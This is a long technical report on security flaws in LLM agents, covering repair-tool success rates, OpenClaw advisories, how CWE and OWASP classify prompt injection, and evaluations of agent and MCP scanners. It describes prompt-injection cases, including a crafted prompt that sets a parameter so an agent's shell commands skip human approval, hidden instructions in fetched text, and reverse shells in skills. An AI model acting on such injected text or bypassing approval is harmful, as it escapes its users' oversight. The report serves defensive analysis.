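On average, a configuration repaired 25.8 per cent of the LLM-in-the-loop flaws and 36.6 per cent of the LLM-ecosystem flaws. The first rate is 10.8 percentage points lower, or about 30 per cent lower in relative terms, though the paper reports the difference as 10.8 per cent.

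The difficulty was very uneven. The rates below pool the attempts of all 20 configurations.

| Use of the model's output | Flaws | Successful repairs | Configurations that repaired none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run as code | 20 | 135 of 400 (34%) | 0 of 20 |
| Run as a database query | 7 | 16 of 132 (12%) | 9 of 20 |
| Choice of tool or arguments | 7 | 12 of 116 (10%) | 12 of 20 |
| Display to a user | 4 | 5 of 64 (8%) | 15 of 20 |
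| Parsing and dispatch | 3 | 33 of 60 (55%) | 1 of 20 |

Almost the whole gap comes from the 18 flaws in the three middle rows. The tools repaired the other 23 flaws in 37 per cent of attempts, nearly the same as the 38 per cent for LLM-ecosystem flaws pooled in the same way. So a flaw doesn't seem to be hard to fix just because it needs a model to act. Ma and colleagues suggest that code execution flaws are easier because the dangerous call, such as `exec` or `eval`, is easy to find. With a query or a tool call, the patch has to separate harmful requests from those the application is meant to carry out.

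The numbers are small, especially for display, where no configuration attempted more than four flaws. In four configurations, the subtype counts do not add up to the reported total, although the errors cancel out over the whole experiment.

Ma and colleagues used a regression to check whether other differences between the two groups could explain the gap. The odds of a successful repair were 42 per cent lower for LLM-in-the-loop flaws, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4 to 65 per cent lower. The result held when they controlled separately for tool, programming language, severity or year. When they controlled for everything together, the estimate shrank to about 22 per cent lower. They treat this as further confirmation but report no interval for it, and the intervals for the separate controls already come close to including no difference.

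The tools may also have struggled with LLM-in-the-loop flaws partly because there was more to change. The developers' own patches for these flaws changed a median of 43 lines, compared with 14 for LLM-ecosystem flaws.

The comparison with conventional software is weaker. The paper reports that the tools did 15.5 per cent worse on LLM-in-the-loop flaws than on conventional ones. This figure is also in percentage points, and it matches the difference between the average of all 20 configurations and the average of only seven published scores. Six of those seven scores come from SWE-bench, which tests ordinary software issues rather than security flaws.

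Among failed repair attempts that produced a patch, 72.3 per cent passed either the security tests or the functionality tests, but not both. In one example, LlamaIndex ran SQL written by a model, and a hostile query could create files on the machine (CVE-2024-12911). The repair tool added a list of forbidden words, which also blocked harmless queries that used one of those words as a name. LlamaIndex's developers had instead used a database feature that refused the dangerous operation however the query was worded.

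ChuanhuChatGPT, a chat interface, displayed a model's output without removing harmful web code (CVE-2024-3402). The repair tool's fix cleaned most messages but missed some that took another path through the program, while the developers' patch cleaned every message when it was displayed. Human programmers also make this mistake, as the bypassed filters in Langroid and Flowise showed.

Newer models will probably repair more of these flaws. GPT-4o, from 2024, repaired an average of 10 per cent of the LLM-in-the-loop group, while GPT-5.2-Codex averaged 36 per cent. It is less clear whether the gap between the two groups will close. OpenHands did almost equally well on both with GPT-5.2-Codex (54 and 56 per cent), but with DeepSeek V4 Pro it repaired 41 per cent of one and 60 per cent of the other.

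### How the choice of source changes the picture

Both studies depend on what people chose to report and how the researchers searched for it. A keyword search misses advisories that never mention language models, even if the package is an agent, and it picks up unrelated packages that do mention them. Huntr's list is skewed towards components that carry a reward. Neither source covers flaws in private products or undiscovered flaws.

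Researchers have studied the flaws in OpenClaw, the agent whose skill registry attackers flooded in early 2026, in two quite different ways, and the contrast shows how much the source matters. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) classified 470 advisories filed between 31 January and 15 April by the part of the system at fault. The gateway, which connects the agent's components, accounted for 121, and the connections to messaging services for 119. Only 11, or 2.3 per cent, concerned the context window, the text the model reads.

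The classification records where each of OpenClaw's flaws lies, not how an attacker reaches it, so 2.3 per cent is not the share of flaws that involve the model. Another 146 advisories concerned the code that carries out tool calls and the rules for which commands may run, and an attacker might need the model to reach some of those flaws.

The mix of categories also changed quickly. In a February count of 190 advisories, command rules were the largest category, at 24 per cent. By April, the number of advisories about them had risen from 46 to 77, but their share had fallen to 16 per cent, in third place, because the gateway and messaging categories grew faster as more researchers joined in. A category's share of reported flaws therefore depends partly on where researchers look.

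In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) studied complaints instead of advisories. They collected more than 25,000 Reddit posts about OpenClaw and 358 issues marked as security-related in its GitHub project, and kept the 162 posts and 180 issues that described a concrete concern. Of the 521 CWE labels they assigned to these reports, 35.3 per cent were for access control problems, 18.4 per cent for exposure of sensitive data, and only 16.7 per cent for injection.

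That order makes sense for reports from users. Someone who runs an agent at home can notice that it sent messages without permission, or that its control page is open to the internet, but is unlikely to notice a missing check in a query. Of the 521 labels, 329 came from Reddit. A label means only that the report contained evidence of a weakness, not that anyone had confirmed an exploitable flaw.

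Akhond and colleagues may also have missed many relevant posts. They used two language models to discard most of the posts, then checked 200 of the discarded ones by hand and found no relevant ones. But they could have found none even if 1.5 per cent of the discarded posts were relevant. That would be about 360 of some 24,000 posts, more than twice as many as they kept.

### What the records do not contain

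GitHub's advisories have no field for whether the software contains a language model or whether an attack depends on one. Shifat and colleagues had to work this out from the documentation of 133 packages, and Ma and colleagues read thousands of records for the same reason. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, built a system of AI agents to sort CVE records from 2021 to 2025 into non-AI flaws, AI supply chain flaws and adversarial attacks on AI. Each team drew the boundary differently, so nobody can add their counts together or use them to follow a trend.

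GCVE's *BCP-05-X-01* (2026) lets a publisher mark that AI helped to write or analyse a vulnerability record. This mark doesn't identify vulnerabilities in AI systems, because it could appear on a record about an ordinary web server and would be missing from a record about prompt injection written entirely by a person.

Some flaws may never get a CVE record, so the records may undercount the cases in which the model matters most. Minutes of the CVE Board, which helps oversee the CVE programme, describe a draft guide from its AI working group on when flaws in AI systems should receive a CVE number. The group reported that most issues arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves. Where the rules are uncertain, it is easier to assign a CVE number to a parser defect than to an agent's leak of a private file through tools that all work as designed.

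Existing records are becoming less complete. NIST, the American standards agency that runs the National Vulnerability Database, aimed to add details such as severity scores and product lists to every CVE, but had struggled to keep up for more than two years. In April 2026 it limited this work to the most critical vulnerabilities, after submissions rose by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025, according to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026). NIST still lists the other vulnerabilities but gives them the lowest priority. A researcher who searches the database's product fields, as Ma and colleagues did, can miss a flaw if those fields are empty.

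GitHub also has a backlog, and many advisories waited for weeks even though it published 1,560 reviewed ones in May 2026, more than five times its usual monthly number, according to its article *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* (2026). Shifat and colleagues stopped collecting data in January, before this surge, so their percentages describe a period when far fewer people were reporting flaws. The same search would now return a larger and possibly quite different set.

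## How the public catalogues classify these flaws

Vulnerability records have no field for the model's part in an attack, so readers have to rely on the description and weakness labels. The labels come from MITRE's CWE catalogue, which has gained three entries about AI since 2024. OWASP publishes two lists of risks that cover many of the same problems, and MITRE keeps separate catalogues of what attackers do. Of these, only CWE is meant for naming the mistake in the software.

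### The weaknesses MITRE links to AI

On 30 April 2026, in CWE 4.20, MITRE published View 1448, a selection of 17 weaknesses for people who build, buy or study AI products. All 17 were already in the catalogue. Thirteen are general software weaknesses, and four are specific to AI:

- CWE-1039: a recognition system, such as one that identifies images, does not properly handle input that someone has altered to mislead it.
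- CWE-1426: a program does not adequately check what a generative model produces.
- CWE-1427: a program builds prompts in a way that leaves the model unable to tell a user's input from the developer's instructions.
- CWE-1434: a developer chooses settings that make a model produce too many wrong or unexpected outputs. MITRE added this one in September 2025.

Of the AI-specific weaknesses, only CWE-1426 and CWE-1427 matter much for agents that run code. Most of the other relevant weaknesses are in the general group, including code injection (CWE-94), operating system command injection (CWE-78), unsafe deserialisation (CWE-502), path traversal (CWE-22) and server-side request forgery (CWE-918). That group includes all six weaknesses that Shifat and colleagues found most often in GitHub's advisories.

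The 4.20 view did not include missing authentication (CWE-306), which let strangers run code on Langflow servers, or SQL injection (CWE-89), the first step in the LangGraph attack. It did include missing authorisation (CWE-862), but that weakness is a failure to check what a caller may do, not who the caller is. The view is a reasonable starting point, but a developer who used it as a complete checklist could have overlooked both missing authentication and SQL injection.

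MITRE notes that attacks are still hard to separate from weaknesses, and that AI researchers treat the distinction between control and data as more fundamental than CWE does. Prompt injection is often explained as data that a model mistakes for a command. CWE defines most weaknesses by what a program does insecurely, whether the cause is its design, its code, its configuration or the data it learned from. By that standard, a program that runs unchecked text as code has the same weakness whether the text came from a web form or a model.

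Nobody should label a vulnerability with the number of the view or of either of its two groups. In its entry for the smaller group, *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*, MITRE tells analysts to consider whether a weakness is unique to AI or a general one that happens to occur in AI software.

### CWE-1427: how a program builds its prompts

MITRE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* illustrates CWE-1427 with a program that asks a chatbot to explain the difference between two weaknesses. The user types two CWE numbers, and the program pastes them into the question. If an attacker types an instruction after the second number, the chatbot follows it.

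MITRE's fix is to accept only input that consists of the letters "CWE", a hyphen and some digits. This works because text in that format cannot contain an instruction. Few agents can restrict their input so tightly. A shop manager's spreadsheet, for example, may contain customers' comments, which can say anything. MITRE rates cleaning user input as highly effective, but that rating seems too high for free text.

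MITRE lists CWE-1427 as a child, or more specific form, of command injection (CWE-77) because it treats a prompt as a command to the model. The comparison is useful, but a prompt lacks the fixed grammar that lets a programmer identify and neutralise special characters in a shell command.

Analysts may label real vulnerabilities with CWE-1427, but MITRE asks them to check first that the fault lies in how the program built the prompt. The root cause might be something else if the program put sensitive information in the prompt, if the attacker bypassed the model's safety training (jailbreaking), or if the program built the prompt from a third-party source that it should not have trusted.

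The last of these is a serious complication for agents because it describes many of the attacks on them, such as the instruction hidden in a concert review that TicketOracle's chatbot read. MITRE does not name a weakness to use instead. It also describes outside sources as potentially malicious in its description of CWE-1427, which suggests that the label does apply. Two careful analysts could therefore cite the same entry and label the concert review differently.

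MITRE's own examples are clearer. In one, prompt injection made a framework fetch data from any address the attacker chose, which MITRE describes as a chain from CWE-1427 to CWE-918. In another, a library that writes database queries ran an attacker's Python code instead of code to draw a chart, a chain from CWE-1427 to CWE-94. The first entry in each chain describes how the attacker influenced the model, and the second describes what the program did with the result.

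### CWE-1426: what a program does with the output

A working group on AI wrote CWE-1426 in June and July 2024, and MITRE published it quickly so that people could start using it. The same release added an example to an older entry, CWE-77, that shows how a model's output can lead to command injection. According to Cisco, the working group takes submissions from the community and discusses whether each is in scope before anyone writes a formal entry.

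MITRE now discourages analysts from using CWE-1426 as a label. It explains in MITRE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output* that the entry may change and that people often misinterpret it. It asks them to look for a well-known weakness underneath, and suggests three:

- CWE-94, if the program feeds the model's output directly into a component that parses and executes code
- CWE-116, if the program should have encoded or escaped the output, for example before showing it on a web page
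- CWE-77, for most prompt injection attacks that add prompts to the model's input or output, or CWE-78 if the result is an operating system command

By this advice, LangChain's maths chain is clearly a case of CWE-94, and that label points to the call the developers had to replace. "Improper validation of generative AI output" would also be accurate, but it would not identify which validation was missing, because a program that displays output needs a different check from one that saves a file or does arithmetic.

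The third suggestion, to use CWE-77, is outdated. MITRE published CWE-1427, a narrower entry than CWE-77, in November 2024, four months after CWE-1426. The CWE-1426 page still included the old advice in April 2025, although MITRE prefers narrow labels. Members of its CWE team said in a May 2026 podcast that choosing an overly broad or discouraged entry is a common mistake.

### What changed in CWE 5.0

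CWE 5.0, released on 28 October 2026, was a large revision that added 16 weaknesses and three views and retired three weaknesses, but it changed little for agents. MITRE's list of changes shows that the AI-specific group kept the same four members. It also shows no change to the labelling advice for CWE-1426 or CWE-1427, so the first remains discouraged and the second allowed. MITRE did revise its notes on CWE-1426, its examples for CWE-1427 and the relationships of the general group.

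Some of the structural changes could help later. According to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), editors can now record that two weaknesses overlap. That would suit CWE-1426 and CWE-94, which both describe a program that runs a model's output unchecked, but the list of changes shows no new relationship for either. Entries can also specify a phase of AI development, such as training or prompting, in which a mistake arises or a tester can find it.

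MITRE also shortened many titles. It removed the bracketed "Code Injection" from the end of CWE-94's title and "SSRF" from the end of CWE-918's, and it cut "command injection" from CWE-77's. This should make people a little less likely to mistake the name of an attack for the name of a defect, though most will probably keep saying "code injection".

For many agent developers, the most useful addition may be a view that collects the weaknesses covered by the Open Source Security Foundation's secure coding guide for Python. The view isn't specifically about AI, but Python is the language of more than half the advisories that Shifat and colleagues collected.

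### OWASP's two lists of risks

OWASP's lists answer a different question from CWE. They are meant to tell a team what could go wrong with a product, and an entry can be an attack, a consequence or a poor design decision. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, announced the list for agents in December 2025:

| Number | Risk | Example given |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent Goal Hijack | EchoLeak |
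| ASI02 | Tool Misuse | Amazon Q |
| ASI03 | Identity and Privilege Abuse | Leaked credentials |
| ASI04 | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | GitHub MCP exploit |
| ASI05 | Unexpected Code Execution | AutoGPT |
| ASI06 | Memory and Context Poisoning | Gemini memory attack |
| ASI07 | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Spoofed messages |
| ASI08 | Cascading Failures | False signals in automated pipelines |
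| ASI09 | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | Persuasive explanations for harmful actions |
| ASI10 | Rogue Agents | Replit |

Unexpected Code Execution is the entry closest to the flaws in LangChain, Semantic Kernel and LangGraph. Judging by its name, it would cover all three, even though they needed different fixes. One developer had to replace an interpreter, another had to check a file path and a third had to restrict a loader. The category is useful in a design review, where the team can consider every way code could run, but much less useful in a bug report.

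OWASP's other list covers language model applications in general. OWASP (2026) published the latest edition on 3 August, and SC Media reports the new order of its entries.

| Risk | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 |
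| Misinformation | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure (system prompt leakage in 2025) | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 |

Improper output handling is the risk that best matches the missing checks in agents that run code. It ranked second in the edition before 2025, when it was called "insecure output handling", and now ranks last.

A lower rank does not necessarily mean that the danger has passed, because a ranking shows only how risks compare with one another. An entry can fall while the number of related incidents stays the same or grows. OWASP attributes the new edition to hundreds of experts and thousands of real incidents, but its announcement does not explain how they turned the incidents into ranks. The ranks could reflect frequency, severity, expert opinion or some mixture.

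The categories also overlap, so any count depends on how people sort the incidents. If a hostile comment leads the spreadsheet agent to write a program and run it with access to the sales database, one analyst might count this as prompt injection, another as improper output handling and a third as excessive agency. If analysts have come to prefer the third label as agents gain more tools, counts of excessive agency would have risen and counts of improper output handling would have fallen with no change in the software. Shifat and colleagues avoided part of this problem by allowing several labels for each advisory.

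OWASP and MITRE also use "excessive agency" differently. OWASP applies it to a system with more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs. MITRE's view lists it as another name for CWE-250, which covers only operations that run with more privilege than necessary. An agent that may delete files without asking anyone has too much autonomy in OWASP's sense, even if its account has exactly the rights the job requires.

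### ATLAS and ATT&CK

MITRE's ATT&CK catalogues what intruders do, such as running commands, stealing credentials or keeping access to a machine. ATLAS is its counterpart for attacks on AI systems. Both classify the attacker's behaviour, such as opening a reverse shell, so they can describe an incident in which no software was defective.

Each catalogue would have a different entry for the earlier order form example, in which a customer's comment led the agent to open a reverse shell.

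| Catalogue | What it lists | How it would describe the order-form incident |
|---|---|---|
| CWE | Mistakes in design or code | Code injection, and possibly unsafe prompt construction |
| OWASP's agent list | Risks | Agent Goal Hijack and Unexpected Code Execution |
| OWASP's model list | Risks | Prompt injection and improper output handling |
| ATLAS | Attacks on AI systems | Prompt injection |
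| ATT&CK | Behaviour of intruders | Commands run through an outbound connection |

The developer needs the first row to repair the agent, while someone monitoring the company's network needs the last because it describes something that a monitoring system can detect. According to SC Media, OWASP has matched its ten model risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS and ATT&CK, so a team can move between them. However, MITRE's D3FEND, a catalogue of defensive techniques, does not link CWE-1426 to any attack or defence.

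In *AGENTLENS*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) based their search of several agents' code on OWASP's ten agent risks, then used CWE to categorise the weaknesses. In the coding agent Aider, one model plans a change and passes it to a second model that edits the files. A setting turned off a check on the first model's output. Lv and colleagues labelled this CWE-693 (protection mechanism failure), a label that would apply equally to a disabled check in a program with no model.

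### Labels in real records

Companies that publish CVE records do not use the AI labels consistently.

| Product | What could happen | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Kiro Web (CVE-2026-136267) | Text repeated by the agent could run commands | CWE-78, CWE-1427 |
| Amazon Strands Agents Tools (CVE-2026-18733) | A prompt could switch off human approval for commands | CWE-1427 |
| GitLab (CVE-2026-15077) | AI code review could reveal other projects' information | CWE-1427 |
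| Salesforce Agentforce Vibes (CVE-2025-64321) | An attacker could manipulate configuration files | CWE-1427 |
| GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code (CVE-2025-62453) | An attacker could bypass a security feature | CWE-1426, CWE-693 |
| Mattermost (CVE-2025-31363) | A model could contact servers it should not reach | CWE-1426 |
| Mattermost (CVE-2025-55074) | Users could see when others had read a channel | CWE-1426 |
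| IBM i (CVE-2026-124158) | A user could run code as an administrator | CWE-1427 |

Amazon wrote the first two records less than four months apart. Both flaws let an attacker run operating system commands through an agent, and they have the same severity scores. A search for CWE-78 will return Kiro Web but not Strands Agents Tools.

Adding CWE-78 to the second record would not quite fix this. Strands Agents Tools has a shell tool that runs commands and normally asks a person to approve them. The record, as listed in GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, describes a crafted prompt that sets a parameter called `non_interactive`, which skips the approval. The flaw was that the model could control whether its own command needed a person's approval. CWE-807, reliance on untrusted inputs in a security decision, covers this. With that label, a developer would have known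 to take the parameter away from the model, whereas CWE-1427 alone might lead them to improve the prompt instead.

The Salesforce record has the same problem. Windsurf's flaw showed why an agent should not be able to write to its own launch settings, and a similar restriction might well have helped here, but CWE-1427 focuses on the prompt. The record for the Semantic Kernel hotel search has the opposite problem because it lists CWE-94 without mentioning a model.

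CWE-1426, *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output*, is rarely used, perhaps because MITRE discourages it. GCVE listed only three records under it in July 2026, and at least one seems misclassified. In CVE-2025-55074, Mattermost did not enforce permissions on its Agents plugin, which is an access control mistake whatever the plugin does. The other Mattermost flaw fits better, but CWE-918 (server-side request forgery) would have described it more clearly, because the company had failed to restrict the domains that the model could contact.

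The IBM record's CWE-1427 label is probably a typing error for CWE-427, which covers programs that search for their libraries in unsafe places. The record describes an unqualified library call in an operating system, with no prompt or model involved.

Mistakes like this matter because the totals are small. CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* listed 32 records with CWE-1427 in early December 2026. That total measures how often publishers chose the label, and is nearly useless as a count of prompt injection flaws.

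CVE records can also name an attack pattern from CAPEC, another MITRE catalogue. Amazon entered command injection in this field in both of its records. It could have used the field to record the attack through the model, leaving the weakness labels to describe the defect.

### When an AI flaw gets a CVE number

Someone has to decide that a flaw deserves a record before anyone can classify it. The CVE Program's working group on AI surveyed its members about specific cases, and in January the CVE Program (2025) called the results "surprisingly mixed". The group was still trying to agree on terms such as "model" and "system".

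On 18 February 2025, the CVE Program published guidance on assigning numbers to AI-related vulnerabilities and publishing records about them. MITRE cites this guidance in View 1448. The working group's draft guide focuses on unsafe loading of model files and prompt injection. When the CVE Board discussed the draft, it also raised the need to distinguish vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits.

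Flaws in how libraries load model files are easy to classify because a library either runs code from a file or it doesn't, and a new version can fix the problem. Prompt injection is harder to classify because a chatbot may do something its maker dislikes without giving an attacker any new access. One November 2026 record concerns REMS, a monitoring product whose assistant could be made to reveal its hidden instructions. OWASP advises developers to assume that people can discover such instructions and to keep passwords out of them. If a developer has followed that advice, it is debatable whether the disclosure is a vulnerability. The record lists it as one, with a medium severity score.

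Many software makers assign CVE numbers to flaws in their own products, and their rules differ. OpenAI (2025) assigns them to security issues that outsiders report, and its policy covers flaws found outside its standard internal security processes. GitLab published a record for its code review flaw even though one of its own employees had found it. Comparing the two companies' CVE counts would therefore be a poor way to judge which has the safer products.

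### Whether AI needs its own weaknesses

The main argument for keeping the existing weaknesses is that the remedy is the same whether the injected text came from a form, a database or a model. A developer who reads "CWE-94" knows to look for the place where text becomes code. The definition already refers to input from an "upstream component", which includes a model. A separate label for models would also split the records. Someone studying code injection would miss the cases under the AI label, and findings from a scanner that checks for the old weakness might not be linked to the new one. MITRE's comparison with second-order SQL injection supports this view, since that attack didn't need a new weakness for the database that carried the attacker's text.

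That argument is strong when a program mishandles the model's output. It is weaker when every component works as intended, as in Microsoft's example of an agent that posts a private file in a public comment. In that case, a label such as "command injection" would lead a developer to look for a bug that doesn't exist.

Another argument for model-specific classes is that a model changes how developers fix and test software. MITRE advises developers to run the same test several times, because a model's responses vary, and to repeat the tests whenever they switch to a new model or change an existing one. If Kiro Web's record had listed only CWE-78 (operating system command injection), readers could not have told from the label that a change of model could affect the risk.

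However, CWE-1427 may apply too broadly, since any agent that reads outside text is open to prompt injection to some degree. A label that applies to nearly every agent does not help distinguish badly built agents from well-built ones. It may also make a flaw seem unavoidable when an ordinary check, such as the path check missing from Semantic Kernel, would have prevented the harm.

A record can list both the classic weakness and prompt injection (CWE-1427), as Amazon did for Kiro Web and MITRE does in its chains. Developers can then use the first label to find the defect, and testers can see from the second that the attack passes through a model. CVE records already accept several weaknesses, so this requires no new format. Listing both seems best for flaws that need the model to act. For a flaw like Langflow's missing login, a second label would mislead. For one like the leaked file, CWE-1427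 may have to be used alone or with a label for poor access control.

A record with two weakness labels lists them without the order that MITRE's chains have, and it does not indicate whether an attacker needs both weaknesses or could use either alone. Only the written description in Kiro Web's record shows that the commands ran because the agent repeated the attacker's text.

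## How security scanners find and should label these threats

Security scanners search software for flaws or malicious content. Developers and registries rely on them because nobody can review every agent, tool server and skill by hand. The maths chain, the LangGraph attack and a skill with a reverse shell each need a different kind of scanner and a different response. Many scanners still put all such findings in one list, and much of what they report is harmless.

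### What each kind of scanner examines

Static analysis examines source code without running it. To trace data to a sink, the scanner starts where outside data enters the program, follows it through assignments and function calls, and reports any path that reaches a sink without a check it recognises. In LangChain's maths chain, the path runs from the user's question through the model to `exec`. A scanner designed for ordinary web applications may stop tracing this path at the model unless someone has configured it to treat the model's output as untrusted.

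A dependency check compares the packages and versions in an application with published advisories, so its accuracy depends on theirs. The record for one Langflow flaw listed only version 1.4.2, so a check based on it would have passed later versions. An upgraded copy of LangGraph also passes, even if the operator has left the loader's strict mode off.

Malware signatures are fingerprints or patterns taken from known malicious files. They work well when attackers reuse the same malware, as the ClawHavoc campaign did. In a model-based review, a language model reads a skill's instructions and code and assesses whether they fit the skill's stated purpose. Such a review might detect an instruction to copy every email to a stranger. An attacker could word that instruction in too many ways for a signature to cover.

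The remaining method is to run the software. The tester sends requests to a working agent, or runs a skill in a sandbox, and records what happens. This gives the most direct evidence, but only about behaviour that the test triggers.

| Kind of scanner | A case it could catch | A case it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Static tracing | The maths chain, where model output reaches `exec` | A private file posted in a public comment by tools that work as designed |
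| Dependency check | A server with a LangGraph version that has a published flaw | A flaw that nobody has reported |
| Malware signatures | The known malware that ClawHavoc skills told users to install | The maths chain, which contains nothing malicious |
| Model-based review | The instruction to copy emails to a stranger | Instructions that a skill fetches from a website after the review |
| Test of running software | A reverse shell that opens when a skill's search function runs | Langflow's missing login, if the tester only sends prompts |

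A static scanner could have found both LangGraph flaws, but it probably would have reported them as unrelated. The forged record reaches the faulty loader through the database results of the faulty query, and few scanners would trace data along that path.

### Static tracing and live tests

Static tracing raises many false alarms when used on agents. In *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran LLMSmith, the call-tracing tool that found flaws in LangChain and other frameworks, on 20 popular open-source agents. Only 10 of its 342 reports described real vulnerabilities. In many of the others, no user could control what reached the sink, or the agent had already checked it. LLMSmith also connected some functions only because their names matched.

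It also missed 25 vulnerabilities, 16 of them because its list of sinks was short. The other nine involved indirect calls, which are common in agents because the program often looks up a tool by the name the model has chosen. The source code then contains no direct call for a scanner to follow.

AgentFuzz uses static analysis only to decide where to test. It tests by directed fuzzing, which means sending a program many varied inputs to steer its execution towards a chosen piece of code.

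1. AgentFuzz lists the sinks in an agent's code and the call chains that lead to them.
2. A language model reads the function names in each chain and writes a request that should make the agent use that feature.
3. AgentFuzz sends the request, records which code ran, and scores how close it came to the sink.
4. It revises the most promising requests, changing either the task or the data in it.
5. When a request reaches the sink, AgentFuzz inserts a harmless test value and checks whether it arrives.

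This process covered 828 places where the 20 agents called a sink. It found 34 vulnerabilities in 14 agents, with no false alarms, which led to 23 CVE numbers. Model charges were at most $6.90 per agent. A model might accept a harmless value but refuse a malicious one, so the researchers also tried to exploit each flaw by hand, and succeeded with all 34.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues report that AgentFuzz found 97 per cent of the vulnerabilities, but that figure is close to circular because AgentFuzz itself had found 34 of the 35 vulnerabilities on the reference list. Their manual check is more informative. They reviewed 83 randomly chosen sink calls that AgentFuzz had passed and found one real vulnerability, in which the agent stored the attacker's text and used it in a later request. At that rate, AgentFuzz would have missed roughly ten vulnerabilities across all 20 agents, and its true detection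 rate would be below 80 per cent, though one case is too few for a firm estimate.

Some static tools now specifically trace data from prompts. *TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 75 open-source repositories. Developers have confirmed seven of the vulnerabilities it found and fixed five.

AgentLens, a tool Lv and colleagues published in November 2026, tests longer conversations. It first draws a graph of an agent's components and marks the suspected weaknesses and existing safeguards. It then looks for paths from outside input to a dangerous operation, and a language model writes a realistic task of up to five turns to test each path. Experts review any resulting violations.

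AgentLens tested 70 paths across five coding agents (Aider, MetaGPT, Goose, Cline and Roo-Code) and confirmed 44 vulnerabilities, taking about 40 minutes per agent. Lv and colleagues also compared it with AgentFuzz and with Agent Audit, a static scanner for agents.

| Agent tested | AgentLens | AgentFuzz | Agent Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| Aider | 8 | 0 | 3 |

AgentFuzz failed on Aider because none of its 30 starting requests reached a sink. Agent Audit wrongly reported dummy keys in Langflow's test files as real passwords.

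The table doesn't show what share of the flaws AgentLens found, because nobody knows how many these agents contain. To estimate that share, the researchers tested AgentLens on 20 published vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, and it found 15 with no false alarms. The same language model working alone found none in one attempt and two in each of two others, so AgentLens's results did not come only from published records the model had memorized. The 20 flaws all had clear consequences and were reproducible on Linux, which probably made them easier to find than average.

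A confirmed result does not always mean an attacker gained anything. In AgentLens's main example, Aider fetched an internal cloud address that a project's README file described as documentation. The simulated user had also asked Aider to fetch that address, and Aider fetches web pages only after the user agrees. On a developer's laptop, fetching the address gives an outsider little. But if the agent runs on a cloud server and a stranger writes the requests, the same behaviour could expose the server's credentials.

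### Scanners for MCP servers

An MCP server can have ordinary coding flaws, and its tool descriptions can also give the model hostile text. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, therefore ran both a conventional code scanner and an MCP-specific one on public servers.

In the more recent *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often such scanners are right. They ran five on the same 100 servers, then tried to reproduce every reported effect in a sandbox. SCAN-MCP is their own tool.

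| Scanner | Method | Reports | Confirmed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | Fixed rules for source code | 141 | 27 | 19% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Model-based analysis | 191 | 70 | 37% |
| Cisco mcp-scanner | Comparison of each tool's code with its description | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Language model alone | Reading of the whole repository | 126 | 64 | 51% |
| SCAN-MCP | Model-based analysis with checks against the code | 150 | 124 | 83% |

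The scanners made different errors. Semgrep flagged dangerous functions that no attacker could reach, and AI-Infra-Guard mistook ordinary error messages for leaks. The model working alone proposed attacks that combined tools with no files or data in common. Cisco's scanner looks for tools whose behavior doesn't match their descriptions, so its result is a poor measure of its value against malicious servers.

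SCAN-MCP also examines combinations of tools. A server may have one tool that writes files and another that runs commands, each with its own restrictions, and together they may allow an attack that neither allows alone. Neither tool calls the other, so a conventional scanner has no path to trace. SCAN-MCP reported 20 such combinations, and Zha and colleagues confirmed 19 of them. When they ran only the last tool in each combination, none of the 19 attacks worked.

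The filters that gave SCAN-MCP its high precision also removed real vulnerabilities. Without them, it produced 519 reports, of which 168 were real. The filters removed 44 of those real vulnerabilities along with 325 unconfirmed reports. AI-Infra-Guard alone found 43 confirmed flaws that SCAN-MCP missed. A developer with time to check more reports might reasonably prefer a less precise scanner, or use two.

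False alarms are also common at larger scale. Chen, An and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking MCP Security*, collected 64,611 different MCP servers and found that existing scanners rated 96.89 per cent of them risky, which gives users little help in choosing one. Fewer than half of the alerts the researchers checked by hand were correct.

Additional model-based reviews can considerably reduce the number of reports, as Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* describes. In a sweep of 19,000 servers, an agent based on Google's Gemini model flagged 17,558 vulnerabilities. A second agent using the same model removed reports that were obviously made up and kept just over 15,000. The company then gave a random sample of 2,287 to an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which accepted 438, or 19 per cent. Either the different model or the different task could explain why this last step was much stricter than the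 one before it.

Some scanners have to start an MCP server to read its tool descriptions. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) notes that mcp-scan, one of the best-known scanners, works this way, so malicious start-up code runs before the scan has finished. Anyone scanning an unfamiliar server should therefore do it in a sandbox. In the same study, mcp-scan detected only four of the malicious servers the researchers generated, and all four had hostile tool descriptions. AI-Infra-Guard detected all ten servers in some groups where mcp-scan detected none. These results are more than a year old, so both tools may have improved since.

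### Scanners for skills

In November 2026, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues tested scanners on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills (*The Devil Wears Markdown*, 2026). They had set each scanner's alarm threshold on a separate collection of 560 skills, except for the model-assisted version of Cisco's scanner, which outputs its own verdict.

| Scanner | Malicious skills flagged (of 80) | Harmless skills flagged (of 60) |
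|---|---|---|
| Microsoft OSS-Detect-Backdoor | 26 | 17 |
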